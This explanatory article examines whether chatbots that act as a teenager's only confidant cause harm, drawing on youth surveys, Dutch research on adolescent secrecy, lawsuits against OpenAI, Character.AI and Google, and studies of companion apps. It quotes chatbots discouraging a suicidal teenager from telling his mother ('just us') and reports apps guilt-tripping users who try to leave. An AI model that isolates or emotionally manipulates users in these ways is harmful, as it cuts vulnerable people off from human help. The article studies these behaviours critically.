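# Why teenagers are especially susceptible to AI that presents itself as their only confidant

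## Confidants, secrets and chatbots in adolescence

A confidant is someone a person trusts with private matters. Teenagers have usually confided in friends and siblings, and sometimes in parents or teachers. In the past few years, many have also begun to confide in chatbots, which are computer programs, such as ChatGPT, that converse in ordinary language. One worry among parents and psychologists is that a chatbot may present itself as the only one who understands the teenager, or suggest that they keep the trouble between the two of them. Isolating behaviour is anything a chatbot says or does that presents it as the user's only or best confidant, or that discourages the user from telling other people.

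The worry rests on a chain of claims. As children grow into teenagers, they tell their parents less. They want to settle more of their own affairs, so a parent's advice can feel like interference. Friends become the people most likely to hear what is going wrong. A chatbot can then take a friend's place, because it answers at any hour and has no troubles of its own. But it won't notice at school that something is wrong, as a friend might. If it also discourages the teenager from telling anyone else, no person knows what the teenager is going through.

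The evidence for these claims is uneven. Psychologists have studied for decades how teenagers deal with parents and friends, while research on teenagers and chatbots is only a few years old. Several steps in the argument could also fail. A teenager may talk to a chatbot as well as friends and lose nothing by it, or may ignore a chatbot's suggestion to keep quiet.

Adolescence begins fairly clearly with puberty but has no clear end. Frijns (2005), in *Keeping Secrets*, a doctoral thesis in psychology from Amsterdam, describes its main task as giving up dependence on parents and learning to govern oneself. What teenagers want is usually called autonomy, which means acting by one's own choice and judgment. Autonomy can include seeking help. For example, a girl who decides for herself to ask her aunt for advice is acting autonomously.

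Surveys of young people and AI cover different age ranges. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), from the Pew Research Center, reports a survey of 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 and one parent of each. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026), a RAND-led study in JAMA Pediatrics, covered 1,009 people aged 12 to 21. A Gallup study of more than 16,000 people, described in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026), covered ages 15 to 22. A figure for "young people" may therefore include both a twelve-year-old at school and a university student living away from home. None of the three surveys compares teenagers with adults of thirty or forty, so they cannot show that teenagers are more susceptible.

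### Secrets, privacy and lies

People use "secret" and "private" loosely, but the argument about chatbots depends on the difference. Frijns illustrates much of it with a girl who comes home from a party and tells her parents about the friends who came, the music and the food, but not about the boy she kissed, because she thinks they would disapprove. The kiss is a secret because she hides it on purpose, which takes some effort, since she has to watch where the conversation is heading. If she had left it out only because she was too full of other news, it would not have been a secret.

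A teenager who doesn't tell her parents that boys came to a party is keeping a secret. She would be lying if she told them that no boys had come. People often lie to protect a secret.

Privacy is harder to distinguish from secrecy. Some of the writers Frijns reviews consider whether the other person has a right to know, and others whether society disapproves of what is hidden. These tests are of little use between a teenager and a parent, who may disagree about those points. Frijns takes a more workable test from the psychologist Catrin Finkenauer, based on whether the person hides the details or hides that there is anything to know. A girl has some privacy if her parents know that she has a boyfriend but not what the two say to each other, whereas she has a secret if they don't know that he exists.

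Disclosure means choosing to tell another person something private. Suppose the girl tells her sister about the kiss that same night but keeps it from her parents. The news is then both disclosed and secret, which makes it a shared secret. If she never tells anyone, it is a private secret (Frijns says "individual"). Research on teenagers links the two kinds of secret to quite different outcomes.

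If she tells only ChatGPT, her secret is still a private one by these definitions, because no other person knows it. It may not feel private to her, since she has put it into words and received a sympathetic answer, perhaps with some sensible advice. Frijns wrote long before such programs existed and does not consider this case. Much of the argument about chatbots as confidants depends on whether telling a machine does for a teenager what telling a sister would, which is an empirical question.

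### Which chatbot, and what place it takes

Companion chatbots are designed to act as a friend, a partner or a character. Character.ai is the one that appears most often in surveys of American teenagers. Teenagers are far more likely to use general-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, which answer questions of any kind. *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* (Faverio and Sidoti, 2025) reports a Pew survey in which 59% of 13- to 17-year-olds had used ChatGPT and 9% had used Character.ai. Teenagers in households earning under $75,000 a year were twice as likely to use Character.ai as those in richer households (14% compared with 7%).

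Teenagers also confide in chatbots that are not sold as companions. Hopelab's *Six Reasons Young People Told Us They Go to AI* (2026) draws on interviews with 30 people aged 14 to 22, and the chatbot they describe confiding in is nearly always ChatGPT. Most teenagers who confide in software probably use the same program that helps them with their homework, so rules that apply only to companion chatbots would not cover them.

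The chatbot's place among a teenager's other confidants matters more than the type of product. One boy in the Hopelab interviews was nervous before an important soccer match. His father's advice to focus on the game did not help much, but ChatGPT's steps for calming down did. The chatbot was one of at least two advisers, and his father knew he was nervous. A young man in the same interviews also turned to ChatGPT, but he did so on a night when he felt empty and had no one else to talk to, so it was his only confidant, at least that night.

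A person can arrive at that second position through compensation or displacement. Compensation means turning to a chatbot because human support is already missing, as with another interviewee, estranged from their family, who asked it for the kind of advice an adult would give. Displacement means giving a chatbot time or trust that would otherwise have gone to people. A young woman who did not want to wait days for a call or a text said, "I go to ChatGPT first before going to people." Her case looks like displacement, but it is hard to be sure from outside, because friends who take days to reply may not have been close confidants to begin with.

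For most young people the chatbot seems to be one confidant among several. Reuters' *Young Europeans turn to AI chatbots for emotional support, survey shows* reports an Ipsos BVA poll of 3,800 people aged 11 to 25 in France, Germany, Sweden and Ireland. Some 51% found it easy to discuss mental health and personal issues with a chatbot, compared with 68% with friends, 61% with parents and only 37% with psychologists. In Gallup's 16 countries, according to Gault, about 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship. This is only partly reassuring, because people keep plenty of secrets even from good friends.

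Other figures suggest that a smaller group relies more heavily on chatbots. Hopelab cites a national survey by the Rithm Project, which studies young people's relationships in the age of AI. The survey found that 18% of American teenagers used AI for personal and relational support, and that nearly half of those who used it for emotional support turned to it more often than to people. If the two groups are roughly the same, slightly under one in ten American teenagers turn to AI for support more often than to people. Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026) describes a survey by the youth organisation Young Life in 11 countries. Over a third of respondents had an AI companion, and most of these found it easier to confide in than "some of their friends or relatives". Almost everyone has some relative they find hard to confide in, so this is weak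 evidence that AI companions have replaced anyone.

### How many confide, and whom they tell

Faverio and Sidoti report that 64% of American teenagers used some kind of chatbot in the autumn of 2025, and about three in ten used one every day. Use also starts before the teens. Chatterjee (2026), in *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots*, reports a survey by Common Sense Media, a group that campaigns on children and technology, in which nearly half of 9- to 12-year-olds had used a chatbot or companion. By age 13 the share was nearly three-quarters.

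Confiding is less common, and how common depends heavily on the question.

| Survey | Ages and place | Use of the chatbot or AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew (McClain and colleagues) | 13–17, United States | Emotional support or advice | 12% |
| Pew (McClain and colleagues) | 13–17, United States | Casual conversation | 16% |
| RAND (McBain and colleagues) | 12–21, United States | Mental health advice | 19.2% |
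| Gallup (Gault) | 15–22, 16 countries | Companionship | 33% |
| Ipsos BVA (Reuters) | 11–25, four European countries | Discussing intimate or personal matters | Nearly half |
| Gallup (Gault) | 15–22, 16 countries | Advice | 68% |

Gallup's 68% presumably includes advice about phones and haircuts, so it is weak evidence about confiding. Its 33% for companionship is more relevant, but it covers countries with very different habits. Almost 40% of young people in Brazil used AI daily, compared with 20% in the United States, Canada and Britain. Gallup's respondents who used AI as a friend were also lonelier than the rest, though the survey could not show whether the loneliness came first, or whether the AI companion added to human company or replaced it.

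The RAND survey comes closest to addressing secrecy. It asked about getting advice or help from a chatbot when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed, which covers a bad mood before an exam as well as serious illness. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that 19.2% had done this by November 2025, up from 13.1% a year earlier. The 2025 figure represents about 8.2 million people and is close to the share who had received counselling from a mental health professional (19.8%). Of those who used chatbots this way, 42.8% did so at least monthly. Almost 92% found the advice somewhat or very helpful, but the researchers warn that this may reflect chatbots' tendency to flatter users.

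The 19.2% includes people aged 18 to 21, whose odds of having sought such advice were 3.65 times as high as those of 12- to 14-year-olds, after adjustment for differences such as sex and region. The share among school-age teenagers must therefore be lower than 19.2%, and Pew's 12% for ages 13 to 17 is probably a better guide.

The finding that drew the most attention was that 63.3% of those who had sought mental health advice from a chatbot had told no one about it. Those who told no one make up about 12% of everyone aged 12 to 21. The 63.3% is based on roughly 190 people, so sampling error alone could move it by about seven points either way, but it would probably still be a majority.

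It is easy to read too much into this, because the question was about telling someone about the chatbot, and a teenager can keep quiet about the chatbot while talking freely about the problem. The boy with the soccer match may never have mentioned ChatGPT to his father, who knew about his nerves. The RAND data also suggest that at least some users had told an adult that something was wrong, since people who had spoken with a physician about their mental health in the previous six months had nearly twice the odds of using a chatbot for it. On the distinction that Frijns draws, failing to mention a chatbot need not be secrecy, since few people announce that they have looked something up.

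Some teenagers have a reason to hide that they turn to chatbots for emotional support. In the Pew survey, only 18% of parents were comfortable with their teenager getting emotional support or advice from a chatbot, and 58% were not, making it the only listed use that a majority were uncomfortable with. About four in ten parents had never talked with their teenager about chatbots. Parents also underestimated chatbot use in general. Only 51% said their teenager used chatbots, while 64% of teenagers said they did, though much of that gap comes from the 28% of parents who were unsure.

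So the RAND finding is only indirect evidence for the last link in the chain. To test that link, researchers would have to ask whether another person knows about the trouble the teenager took to the chatbot. The 63.3% figure does show that, for most of these users, nobody else was in a position to ask what the chatbot had advised, or to object if it had told the teenager to keep quiet.

Surveys of use cannot show how often chatbots advise young people to keep things from others, because they record what young people bring to the chatbot and not how it replies. Some early reports came from parents. For *Teens are having disturbing interactions with chatbots*, Chatterjee (2025) spoke with Keri Rodrigues, president of the National Parents Union, an American advocacy group. Rodrigues had heard from many parents who watched chatbots claim to be their child's best friend and encourage the child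 to tell the chatbot everything. Her account is second-hand and gives no figures. Claiming to be the best friend already counts as isolating behaviour, but a child could follow the encouragement to tell a chatbot everything and still talk to everyone else.

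## How a chatbot comes to act as the only one who understands

A chatbot can become a teenager's main confidant without claiming to be one. Suppose a girl has quarrelled with her best friend and wants to talk about it at midnight. Her other friends are asleep, but a chatbot answers within seconds. If it stores details from earlier conversations, it may bring up a similar quarrel from March, and she doesn't have to explain who everyone is. It will probably agree that her friend was unfair, partly because it has only her side of the story and partly because chatbots tend to agree with their users.

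A chatbot's constant availability, memory and agreement are design features, and none of them is isolating behaviour on its own. Memory, for example, saves a student from repeating which exam she is taking. But together they can make people look worse by comparison. When a girl is upset, her mother may be tired, may have forgotten what happened in March and may think her daughter was partly to blame. The girl could conclude that the chatbot understands her best, even if it never says so.

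The other behaviours are things a chatbot says about itself or other people. It may promise her that it will always be there. It may suggest that it knows her better than her family and friends do. It may advise her not to tell her mother about the quarrel. When she says goodnight, it may press her to stay.

The comparison and the advice not to tell are plainly isolating behaviour. A promise to always be there is harder to classify, because a kind aunt might make the same promise, though she wouldn't be available at every hour of the night. Pressure to stay in the conversation mostly makes the girl lose sleep. It comes closer to isolating behaviour if the chatbot adds that it exists only for her, since that suggests an exclusive bond.

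Chat transcripts are better evidence of what a chatbot says than of the effects of its design. A transcript records a promise or a piece of advice, but it doesn't show that everyone else was asleep when the chatbot replied.

### The case of Adam Raine

The most detailed public example comes from a lawsuit. Adam Raine, a Californian schoolboy, was 16 when he died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria, later found his conversations with ChatGPT on his devices. In August 2025 they sued OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Their lawyers, Edelson PC, quote the conversations at length in the *First Amended Complaint*, filed that October.

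Adam started using ChatGPT in September 2024 for geometry and chemistry homework, and also asked it about universities and the rules for teenage drivers. Late that autumn he told ChatGPT that he felt lonely and anxious, and that he had felt nothing when his dog and his grandmother died. ChatGPT offered to talk more about this. He first mentioned suicide in December. He was still attached to his family during these months, and told ChatGPT that he lived for them.

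According to the lawyers, by March 2025 he was averaging 3.7 hours a day on ChatGPT, often until after two in the morning. He had left the memory feature on, as it was by default, and it had stored his age and his description of ChatGPT as his "primary lifeline".

Several of the replies that the lawyers quote clearly encourage isolation. When Adam wrote that he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother, ChatGPT answered that his brother had "only met the version of you you let him see", but that it had seen everything and was still his friend. The reply compared ChatGPT favourably with his brother and promised loyalty. In late March he told ChatGPT that nobody else knew about his suicide attempts, and it thanked him for trusting it. It told him "You're not invisible to me" after he tried to get his mother to notice an injury from another attempt and she said nothing.

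A few days later Adam described a difficult talk with his mother about his mental health. ChatGPT replied that for now it was "honestly wise" not to confide in her about such pain. He then wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans in his room so someone would find it and stop him. ChatGPT urged him not to leave the sign and added, "Let's make this space the first place where someone actually sees you." It offered to help him work out who might be safest to tell if he ever wanted to talk to someone, or to "keep it just here, just us".

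In Frijns's terms, Adam was trying to turn his attempts from a private secret into a shared one. He had shown his mother the injury and was thinking of leaving something for his family to find. If the quotations are fair, ChatGPT discouraged him when he was closest to telling someone.

*OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) quotes the family's central claim about isolation, that ChatGPT "positioned itself as the only confidant who understood Adam". The family's lawyers blame deliberate design choices: the memory feature, human-like expressions of empathy, excessive agreement and round-the-clock availability. They also allege that in May 2024 OpenAI instructed ChatGPT to give users who raised suicide a space to feel heard, and never to "change or quit the conversation". Matthew Raine (2025), testifying to a US Senate committee, called his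 son a typical 16-year-old "looking for a confidant to help him find his way".

OpenAI called the death devastating but denied responsibility. In its November 2025 answer to the court, it argued that ChatGPT had directed Adam to "crisis resources and trusted individuals more than 100 times". It said that he had experienced suicidal thoughts for several years before he used ChatGPT, and that he had found information about suicide elsewhere, including on another AI platform. It also argued that he had got round ChatGPT's warnings by pretending to invent a character, and that his use of the program broke OpenAI's terms of service.

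The figure of 100 is weaker evidence against the claim of isolation than it might seem, because a chatbot can recommend a trusted adult one day and advise against telling a mother a few days later. In the "just us" reply, ChatGPT offered both to help find someone to tell and to keep the secret.

OpenAI also said that Adam had told ChatGPT he repeatedly reached out to people he trusted and they ignored him. On that account, he turned to ChatGPT to compensate for human support that he felt had already failed. The family alleges that ChatGPT displaced his relationships with people. Both may have happened, since a boy whose mother has missed a signal is likely to be more receptive to a chatbot that claims to have seen it.

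The case is now part of a larger proceeding. At the end of January 2026, San Francisco judge Stephen Murphy ordered 13 suits against OpenAI to be coordinated so that the parties can deal with shared evidence and legal questions together, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). The Raines' suit was still pending in November 2026.

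Most of the people in these cases are not teenagers. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists the ages given in the motion that led to the order. Only two of the motion's eight cases involved minors, Adam and a 17-year-old. Three of the five people who had died were adults, the oldest 48. The lawsuits by themselves therefore give no reason to think teenagers are more susceptible than anyone else.

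### Other lawsuits

Families had already sued Character.AI, which makes the companion chatbot of that name. One was Megan Garcia, whose son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in 2024, aged 14, after he became romantically attached to one of its characters. Bloomberg Government reported that the judge let most of the family's claims proceed and rejected the company's argument that the US Constitution protected the chatbot's output as free speech. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle several suits by teenagers' families, according to The New Indian Express' *Google sued over suicide-related AI chats on school computer* (2026). The settlements make a court less likely to examine what those chatbots said.

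In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), an American group that brings cases against technology companies, announced three new suits against OpenAI. One concerns Mathias Habib, who died by suicide at 15. His family alleges that over about three months ChatGPT drew him into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. The plaintiffs in the other two suits, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, allege that ChatGPT caused them psychosis, from which they are recovering. The group accuses ChatGPT of creating dependency, but does not claim in its announcement that ChatGPT told Mathias to keep anything secret. His case may therefore concern the harm a persuasive chatbot can do without isolating the user.

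In a suit filed against Google in early November 2026, lawyers for a 13-year-old girl from North Carolina allege that AI Mode, a feature of Google's search engine that runs on its Gemini model, coached her to hide her distress from her parents, siblings and friends. EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026) gives the lawyers' account. The girl, whom they call Emma, began using AI Mode on a school laptop in December 2025, and by March she was exchanging thousands of messages a month with it. She wrote during this time that she was probably severely depressed "but no one knows". Her parents intervened after school monitoring software flagged a document she had written, and she survived.

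The New Indian Express reported that Emma's school had blocked ChatGPT and the Gemini app but not Google's search engine. Google said it was reviewing the claims and AI Mode includes safeguards against self-harm. Her lawyers are suing partly under California's companion chatbot law, so the court may have to decide whether a search tool can count as a companion chatbot.

If the quotations in these suits are genuine, chatbots have made isolating statements to teenagers in serious trouble. Both sides in the Raine case rely on the same conversations, which is some reason to think the quoted words are authentic.

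We can't tell from the quoted passages how often this happens. The Raines' lawyers chose the passages, shortened many of them, and had an incentive to pick the worst. The Volokh Conspiracy likewise calls the plaintiffs' motion "a partisan presentation". OpenAI has an equal incentive to quote the referrals to crisis lines. Readers would need the full record to judge how typical the "just us" reply was. That record would still cover only one unusual user, because teenagers who ignored such a remark or told their parents anyway have no reason to sue.

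Proving that the chatbot's words caused Adam's death is harder still. In Tech Justice Law's *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025), Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, said he would show a jury that "Adam would be alive today if not for OpenAI" and Altman's decisions. A transcript doesn't show what would have happened otherwise, so the jury would have to judge whether Adam would have confided in his mother if ChatGPT had encouraged him to.

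### Measuring isolating behaviour

Researchers can better estimate how often chatbots act this way by sending many of them the same messages and classifying the replies. Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) did this in *INTIMA* with four models: Google's Gemma-3, Microsoft's Phi-4, OpenAI's o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude-4. They drew 31 themes, such as loneliness, grief and preferring the chatbot to people, from Reddit posts in which people described close relationships with chatbots. They then used other models to write 368 messages that a user might send, and each of the four models answered each message once.

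Another model, Qwen-3, then rated every reply for four traits that reinforce companionship: agreeing too readily, expressing human feelings, trying to keep the user talking, and isolating the user. It also rated each reply for four traits that set limits, such as pointing the user towards other people or admitting to being a program.

One message came from a user who felt the chatbot was "the only one who truly understands me". Claude-4 thanked the user but encouraged them to look after their human relationships too. Phi-4 mentioned professional counsellors. OpenAI's o3-mini replied that it was there at any time, but added that the user deserved care from the people around them. Gemma-3 answered that the message meant "so much" to it and that it was grateful for the user too.

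All four models reinforced companionship more than they set limits, Gemma-3 the most and Phi-4 the least. But isolation was the rarest of the four reinforcing traits, and when Qwen-3 detected it, the rating was usually low or medium. Isolation appeared most often in replies to messages about intimate relationships or personal troubles.

The result is encouraging, but the study defined isolation strictly. A reply counted only if it explicitly presented the AI as superior to people, as ChatGPT's remark about Adam's brother did. Telling a lonely user "I'm here anytime" would count in another category. The study therefore suggests that chatbots rarely compare themselves openly with family and friends, at least in a first reply, but often make warmer statements that could lead to such comparisons.

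A chatbot may respond differently late in a long conversation than it does in its first reply. The Los Angeles Times (2025) reported that, after the Raines sued, OpenAI said some of its safeguards for users in distress might not work in longer conversations. A chatbot's tendency to mention other people could also weaken as a conversation gets longer.

In *Beyond Small Talk*, Kwok, Ning and colleagues (2026) tested whether a user's earlier confidences change a chatbot's later replies. They had a model play users with different worries and varied how much each user had already confided. The same user might mention some sketches at work in the least personal history and confess to feeling like a fraud in the most personal one. They then compared replies to messages that were equally personal but followed different histories. For each history, they ran 126 conversations with each of four models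 and scored the replies with three sets of measures, including INTIMA's.

The chatbots' replies depended on the history of the conversation, particularly in whether they accepted or challenged the user's view of things. The total amount of deep disclosure mattered more than any single vulnerable moment or the order in which things came out. The effect lasted for several turns after the user had returned to small talk. Kwok and colleagues compared eight models with human supporters and found that, on several behaviours, the models differed from people most consistently when users pulled back after confiding something, rather than when they opened up.

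A chatbot that has stored months of the girl's troubles may therefore respond to her quarrel differently from one that has no record of her, even if she types the same words. The most noticeable change in the study was in whether the chatbot accepted or challenged the user's account, so it doesn't follow that a long history makes a chatbot speak badly of her friends.

Pressure to stay is easier to test, since the chatbot either lets the user go or doesn't. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined six companion apps. In 200 conversations per app, a model posing as a user exchanged four messages with the chatbot and then said goodbye. The researchers classified the replies by hand, counting a reply as manipulative if, for instance, it tried to make the user feel guilty, ignored the goodbye or hinted at something the user would miss.

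The share of goodbyes that received a manipulative answer was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai, an average of 37.4%. The sixth app, Flourish, which offers wellbeing support, produced no manipulative answers. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. The answers closest to isolating behaviour implied that the chatbot would suffer if the user left. These made up about a fifth of the manipulative answers, or roughly 8% of all goodbyes in the other five apps.

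In a separate experiment, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Each person received one of six replies and could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

| Chatbot's reply to the goodbye | Average time the person stayed | Average number of further messages |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| It has one more thing to say first | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
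| It grabs the user by the arm (in role-play) | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| It protests that it never got an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| It is surprised that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| It exists only for the user and needs them | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

Every tactic kept people longer than an ordinary goodbye did. Curiosity explained much of the effect of "one more thing", and anger explained some of the extra messages that followed the other tactics. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. In a sample of those who wrote back, three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave, many of them politely, as if to avoid hurting the chatbot's feelings.

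The plea that the chatbot existed only for the user had the weakest effect, but the participants were 42 years old on average and had known the chatbot for only 15 minutes. The researchers had expected guilt to play little part after so short a time, because it usually depends on established closeness. A 15-year-old who has talked to the same character every night for months might react differently. None of these studies compares teenagers with adults, either in how chatbots treat them or in how they respond.

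### How it can happen without anyone intending it

The Raines' lawyers argue that OpenAI built ChatGPT to make people depend on it. *AI Product Liability* (2026), by the law firm K&L Gates, describes this argument as part of a wider strategy in which plaintiffs recast bad answers as faults in the AI's design. Whether or not OpenAI intended to create dependence, isolating behaviour could arise in at least three ways without anyone deciding to produce it.

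One cause is the way companies train chatbots. They commonly ask people which of two replies they prefer, train a second model to predict those preferences, and then adjust the chatbot until its replies score well. Suppose a girl tells a chatbot about a quarrel, and one possible reply is "I'm always here for you" while the other is "Have you talked to your mother about this?" Many people would pick the first because it sounds kinder. They are judging one exchange, and won't see what happens after she has received a hundred replies like it. The chatbot can therefore become steadily more agreeable and devoted even though no one asked for that.

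A company can release an excessively flattering chatbot and later decide that it made a mistake. OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT in late April 2025, a week after releasing it, because the program had become "overly supportive but disingenuous", according to Lawdragon (2026), a legal magazine. The Raines' lawyers quote OpenAI's admission in their complaint. By Lawdragon's dates, though, the update came out after Adam had died, so it can't explain his conversations.

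Kaffee and colleagues also suspect that training is a cause. All four models correctly explained their limits when a user said that the chatbot was growing or learning, but they set boundaries less reliably when a user was emotionally dependent. Since the models were evidently capable of setting boundaries, the researchers conclude that training has put users' satisfaction ahead of their psychological safety. They inferred this from the replies and did not compare different ways of training. The models also varied more than that conclusion suggests. With vulnerable users, Claude-4 and Gemma-3 set the fewest boundaries, while o3-mini and Phi-4 set more.

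Commercial goals can also lead a chatbot to act this way. Companion apps earn money from subscriptions, advertisements and extra features, so they gain when people stay longer. A company might test two versions of a chatbot and keep the one with longer conversations, without learning that it works by making people feel bad about leaving. Flourish, the app with no manipulative goodbyes, belongs to a company with a stated public purpose and sold no extras at the time. That fits the commercial explanation, but Flourish is only one app, and unlike most of the others, it offers a single supportive companion instead of many characters. However, Replika also offers a single companion, and it answered 31% of goodbyes manipulatively.

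The third route is through the characters that chatbots play. On Character.ai, PolyBuzz and Talkie, people talk to invented figures, and De Freitas and colleagues tested some of the most popular ones. A character written as a possessive boyfriend will object when the user wants to leave, because that is what such a boyfriend does in stories. About 13% of the manipulative answers used the language of physical restraint, which resembles romance fiction more than a company's plan for keeping customers. This becomes a problem when the user stops role-playing. If a girl tells the character that her real mother is worried about her, it may still answer as a jealous boyfriend would.

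## When keeping secrets from parents does harm

A chatbot that advises a girl to keep something from her mother is recommending what most teenagers already do sometimes. In *The Role of Self-Disclosure and Secrecy in Adolescent–Parent Relationships*, Finkenauer, Frijns and Akkuş describe a large Dutch survey of 12- to 19-year-olds. Most had a secret they had shared with someone, while only a third had one they had told nobody.

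Few parents would be alarmed by most of the teenagers' secrets. More than half concerned romance or sex, such as having a crush or kissing someone. A quarter were about family and a quarter about friends. Smaller shares concerned feelings of inadequacy (22%), wrongdoing such as stealing (17%) and plans for the future, such as becoming a top model (17%).

Secrets of this kind also have uses. A girl who tells her best friend, but not her parents, about a kiss gains some independence and strengthens the friendship. Finkenauer and colleagues add that the friend's reaction can help her judge whether her parents would be as angry as she fears.

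Teenagers don't hide everything. Lavoie and Talwar (2022), in *Theory of Mind and Concealing vs. Forthcoming Communication in Adolescence*, gave 90 young people aged 12 to 14 short stories about a character with a reason to conceal something, such as avoiding punishment or embarrassment. The participants most often predicted that the character would tell the truth, and they expected more openness with friends than with parents. But they were predicting what a fictional child would do, and they may be less honest themselves.

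### Secrets that nobody else knows

The harm seems to begin when a teenager tells nobody. Frijns and Finkenauer (2009), in *Longitudinal associations between keeping a secret and psychosocial adjustment in adolescence*, surveyed 278 Dutch teenagers aged 13 to 18 twice, six months apart. Keeping a secret from everyone predicted more depressed mood and loneliness, less self-control, poorer relationships and a less clear sense of identity.

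Some of the teenagers confided a private secret or started keeping one between the two surveys, which allows a better comparison. Those who confided their secret had fewer problems after six months than those who kept it. Those who started keeping one had more problems than those who did not. But the teenagers chose whether to confide. A boy might have told his secret because he had made a close friend, and the friendship could have cheered him up even if he had kept the secret.

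Teenagers who tell no one a secret are also keeping it from their parents, so the 2009 result doesn't show whether the harm comes from keeping it from parents or from keeping it from everyone. *Shared secrets versus secrets kept private are linked to better adolescent adjustment* (Frijns, Finkenauer and Keijsers, 2013) compared private with shared secrets among 790 Dutch teenagers. Those with private secrets reported more delinquency, physical complaints, depressed mood and loneliness, and had poorer relationships. Those with shared secrets had no more of these problems than other teenagers, and they were better at dealing with people.

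Best friends were the most common confidants (67%), well ahead of mothers (27%) and fathers (17%), though 60% of the teenagers had told someone in the family. Teenagers who shared a secret with their parents were less delinquent, while those who shared one with a best friend were less lonely.

If these results are right, a girl who keeps something from her mother but tells her best friend is probably fine. A chatbot that talks her out of telling her mother would do much less damage than one that talks her out of telling anyone.

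Finkenauer and colleagues report that the subject of a secret did not predict whether a teenager had shared it. This is some evidence against the explanation that teenagers keep the worst things to themselves and those things make them unhappy. But the subjects were broad, and "conflicts with parents" could mean an argument about bedtime or something far more serious. Lonely teenagers may also have private secrets because they have nobody to tell.

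### Hiding something and not mentioning it

Some teenagers tell their parents little without hiding anything. In *What parents don't know and how it may affect their children*, Frijns, Keijsers and colleagues (2010) tested whether the difference between not telling and hiding matters. They surveyed 309 Dutch teenagers from two-parent families four times, a year apart, starting when they were about 13. Three questions covered how much the teenagers told their parents, for instance about how school had been, and two covered how much they hid, such as what they did at weekends. Earlier researchers had often combined all five answers into one measure of openness.

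Frijns and colleagues separated how much teenagers told their parents from how much they hid. Telling parents more did not predict less depression or delinquency. Hiding more predicted greater delinquency in every interval between surveys, but it predicted greater depression only in the first, from about age 13 to 14. That association was modest, with a standardised coefficient of 0.19. If two 13-year-olds were equally depressed and told their parents equally much, but one was more secretive by one standard deviation, the more secretive one would on average score about a fifth of a standard deviation higher on depression a year later.

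The measure of secrecy was crude. It had only two questions, both about free time, while the questions about telling parents things were mostly about school. The researchers also didn't ask whether friends knew what the parents did not.

Still, the distinction helps interpret the RAND survey, where most of those who had sought mental health advice from a chatbot had told no one about it. The Dutch study gives some reason to worry about a girl who is actively hiding what is troubling her, but none if she has merely not mentioned the chatbot.

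Frijns and colleagues suggest four reasons why hiding might matter more than silence:

- Bad experiences may simply affect people more than good ones.
- People hide things that matter to them, whereas much of what they tell is trivial.
- Concealment takes effort, which may wear a person down.
- A teenager who hides a problem never hears her parents' view of it and gets no help from them.

Research on adults casts doubt on the idea that secrets do harm because hiding them takes effort. In *The New Psychology of Secrecy*, Slepian (2024) reviews several studies in which people felt worse the more often their minds wandered to a secret. How often they had to conceal it in conversation made no further difference. People spend far more time thinking about a secret on their own than dodging questions about it, and these thoughts can make them feel ashamed and isolated. This could explain why telling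 one friend helps a girl who still has to hide the secret from her parents.

### Age and country

Keeping secrets from parents stopped predicting depression after early adolescence. Frijns and colleagues suggest that this may be because friendships deepen with age and friends can make up for silence at home, but this is a guess, since they had no data on what the friends knew. MDedge's *Secrecy, Nondisclosure in Adolescence Explored* quotes Keijsers, a co-author of the Dutch study, on the same change with age. Laird took a stricter view of the 11- and 12-year-olds he had studied, saying "it's hard to imagine that keeping secrets in any situation is good."

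The link with depression may not hold generally, even among younger teenagers. For *Cross-Cultural Examination of Links between Parent–Adolescent Communication and Adolescent Psychological Problems* (2020), Kapetanovic, Rothenberg and colleagues interviewed 1,087 teenagers from 12 cultural groups in nine countries at about 13 and again at about 15. Secrecy from parents at 13 predicted slightly more aggression, rule-breaking and similar behaviour two years later, with coefficients between 0.05 and 0.12. The researchers found no sign that this association differed between the groups.

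Secrecy predicted later anxiety, sadness and loneliness only in Colombia (0.28) and Jordan (0.20), and not in Sweden, Italy or any of the three American groups. Most groups had fewer than 100 teenagers, so the study could have missed a modest effect in some of them. Even so, the evidence that keeping things from parents makes teenagers depressed is weaker than the Dutch results alone suggest. The evidence that private secrets do harm is more consistent, but much of it comes from one small group of Dutch researchers.

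If the pattern with age is real, a chatbot's advice to keep secrets from parents would be riskiest for 12- and 13-year-olds, because they have had less time to build friendships that could replace a parent's help. But they seem less likely than older teenagers to ask a chatbot for advice about their feelings.

### Whether secrecy causes the distress

The surveys offer little evidence that distress leads to secrecy, as it might if depressed teenagers withdrew and stopped telling people things. In the Dutch study, depression did not significantly predict later secrecy. The estimate for the first year was positive (0.10) but too uncertain to be strong evidence. In the 12-culture study, anxiety and sadness at 13 had no effect on secrecy at 15.

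Bad behaviour led to secrecy in both studies, which is unsurprising, since a teenager who shoplifts has a reason to hide it. In the 12-culture study, this effect (0.13 to 0.22) was about twice as large as the effect of secrecy on later behaviour.

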